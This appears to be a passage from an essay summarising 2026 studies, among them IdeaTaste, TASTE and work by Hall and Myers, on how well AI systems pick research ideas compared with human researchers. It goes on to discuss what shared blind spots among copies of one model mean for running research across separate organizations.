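Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in *IdeaTaste* whether many AI researchers would pursue different ideas. They gave AI systems the research literature up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. A judging model checked whether a proposal and a paper shared a problem, motivation, approach or research plan. On average, the proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another.

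When Zhong and colleagues expanded groups of 300 proposals from two of the models by up to 17 times, the match with human ideas improved little and leveled off far below the human standard. Giving each system a topic made the proposals more varied. For K2 Horizon 375B, one of the six models tested, the diversity score in machine learning systems rose from 49 to 83, close to the human papers' 85. But its score for matching human ideas rose only from 0.9 to 1.2, compared with 13.6 for the human papers. A manager can spread AI systems across subjects this way, but they still mostly miss the approaches that people choose.

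Reviewers thought the missed approaches were more likely to succeed than the AI alternatives. Without knowing which documents came from AI, they rated the expected success of human papers that no AI proposal matched at 72 out of 100, compared with 47 for AI proposals with no human counterpart. That comparison favors people, because their ideas had already led to papers. Zhong and colleagues also did not test any flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger systems may do better.

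Other late-2026 tests also find that AI is better at carrying out research than at choosing it. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time about which of two AI safety proposals was better, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. They point out how quickly AI is solving hard open problems in mathematics. In mathematics, the problem is often already known, and a computer can check the proof.

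AI already weakens the case for many separate organizations when methods have a clear score and tests that need few resources, as with optimizers or faster software. AI agents have beaten a human record in an optimizer contest, and a single program could run thousands of such searches. AI weakens the case much less for decisions such as whether to train GPT-3 or release a chatbot, which nobody can reliably score in advance. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so a program that used thousands of them as researchers could have far fewer independent judgments. Several differently trained models might help, but they would probably still have much in common if one organization trained them all.
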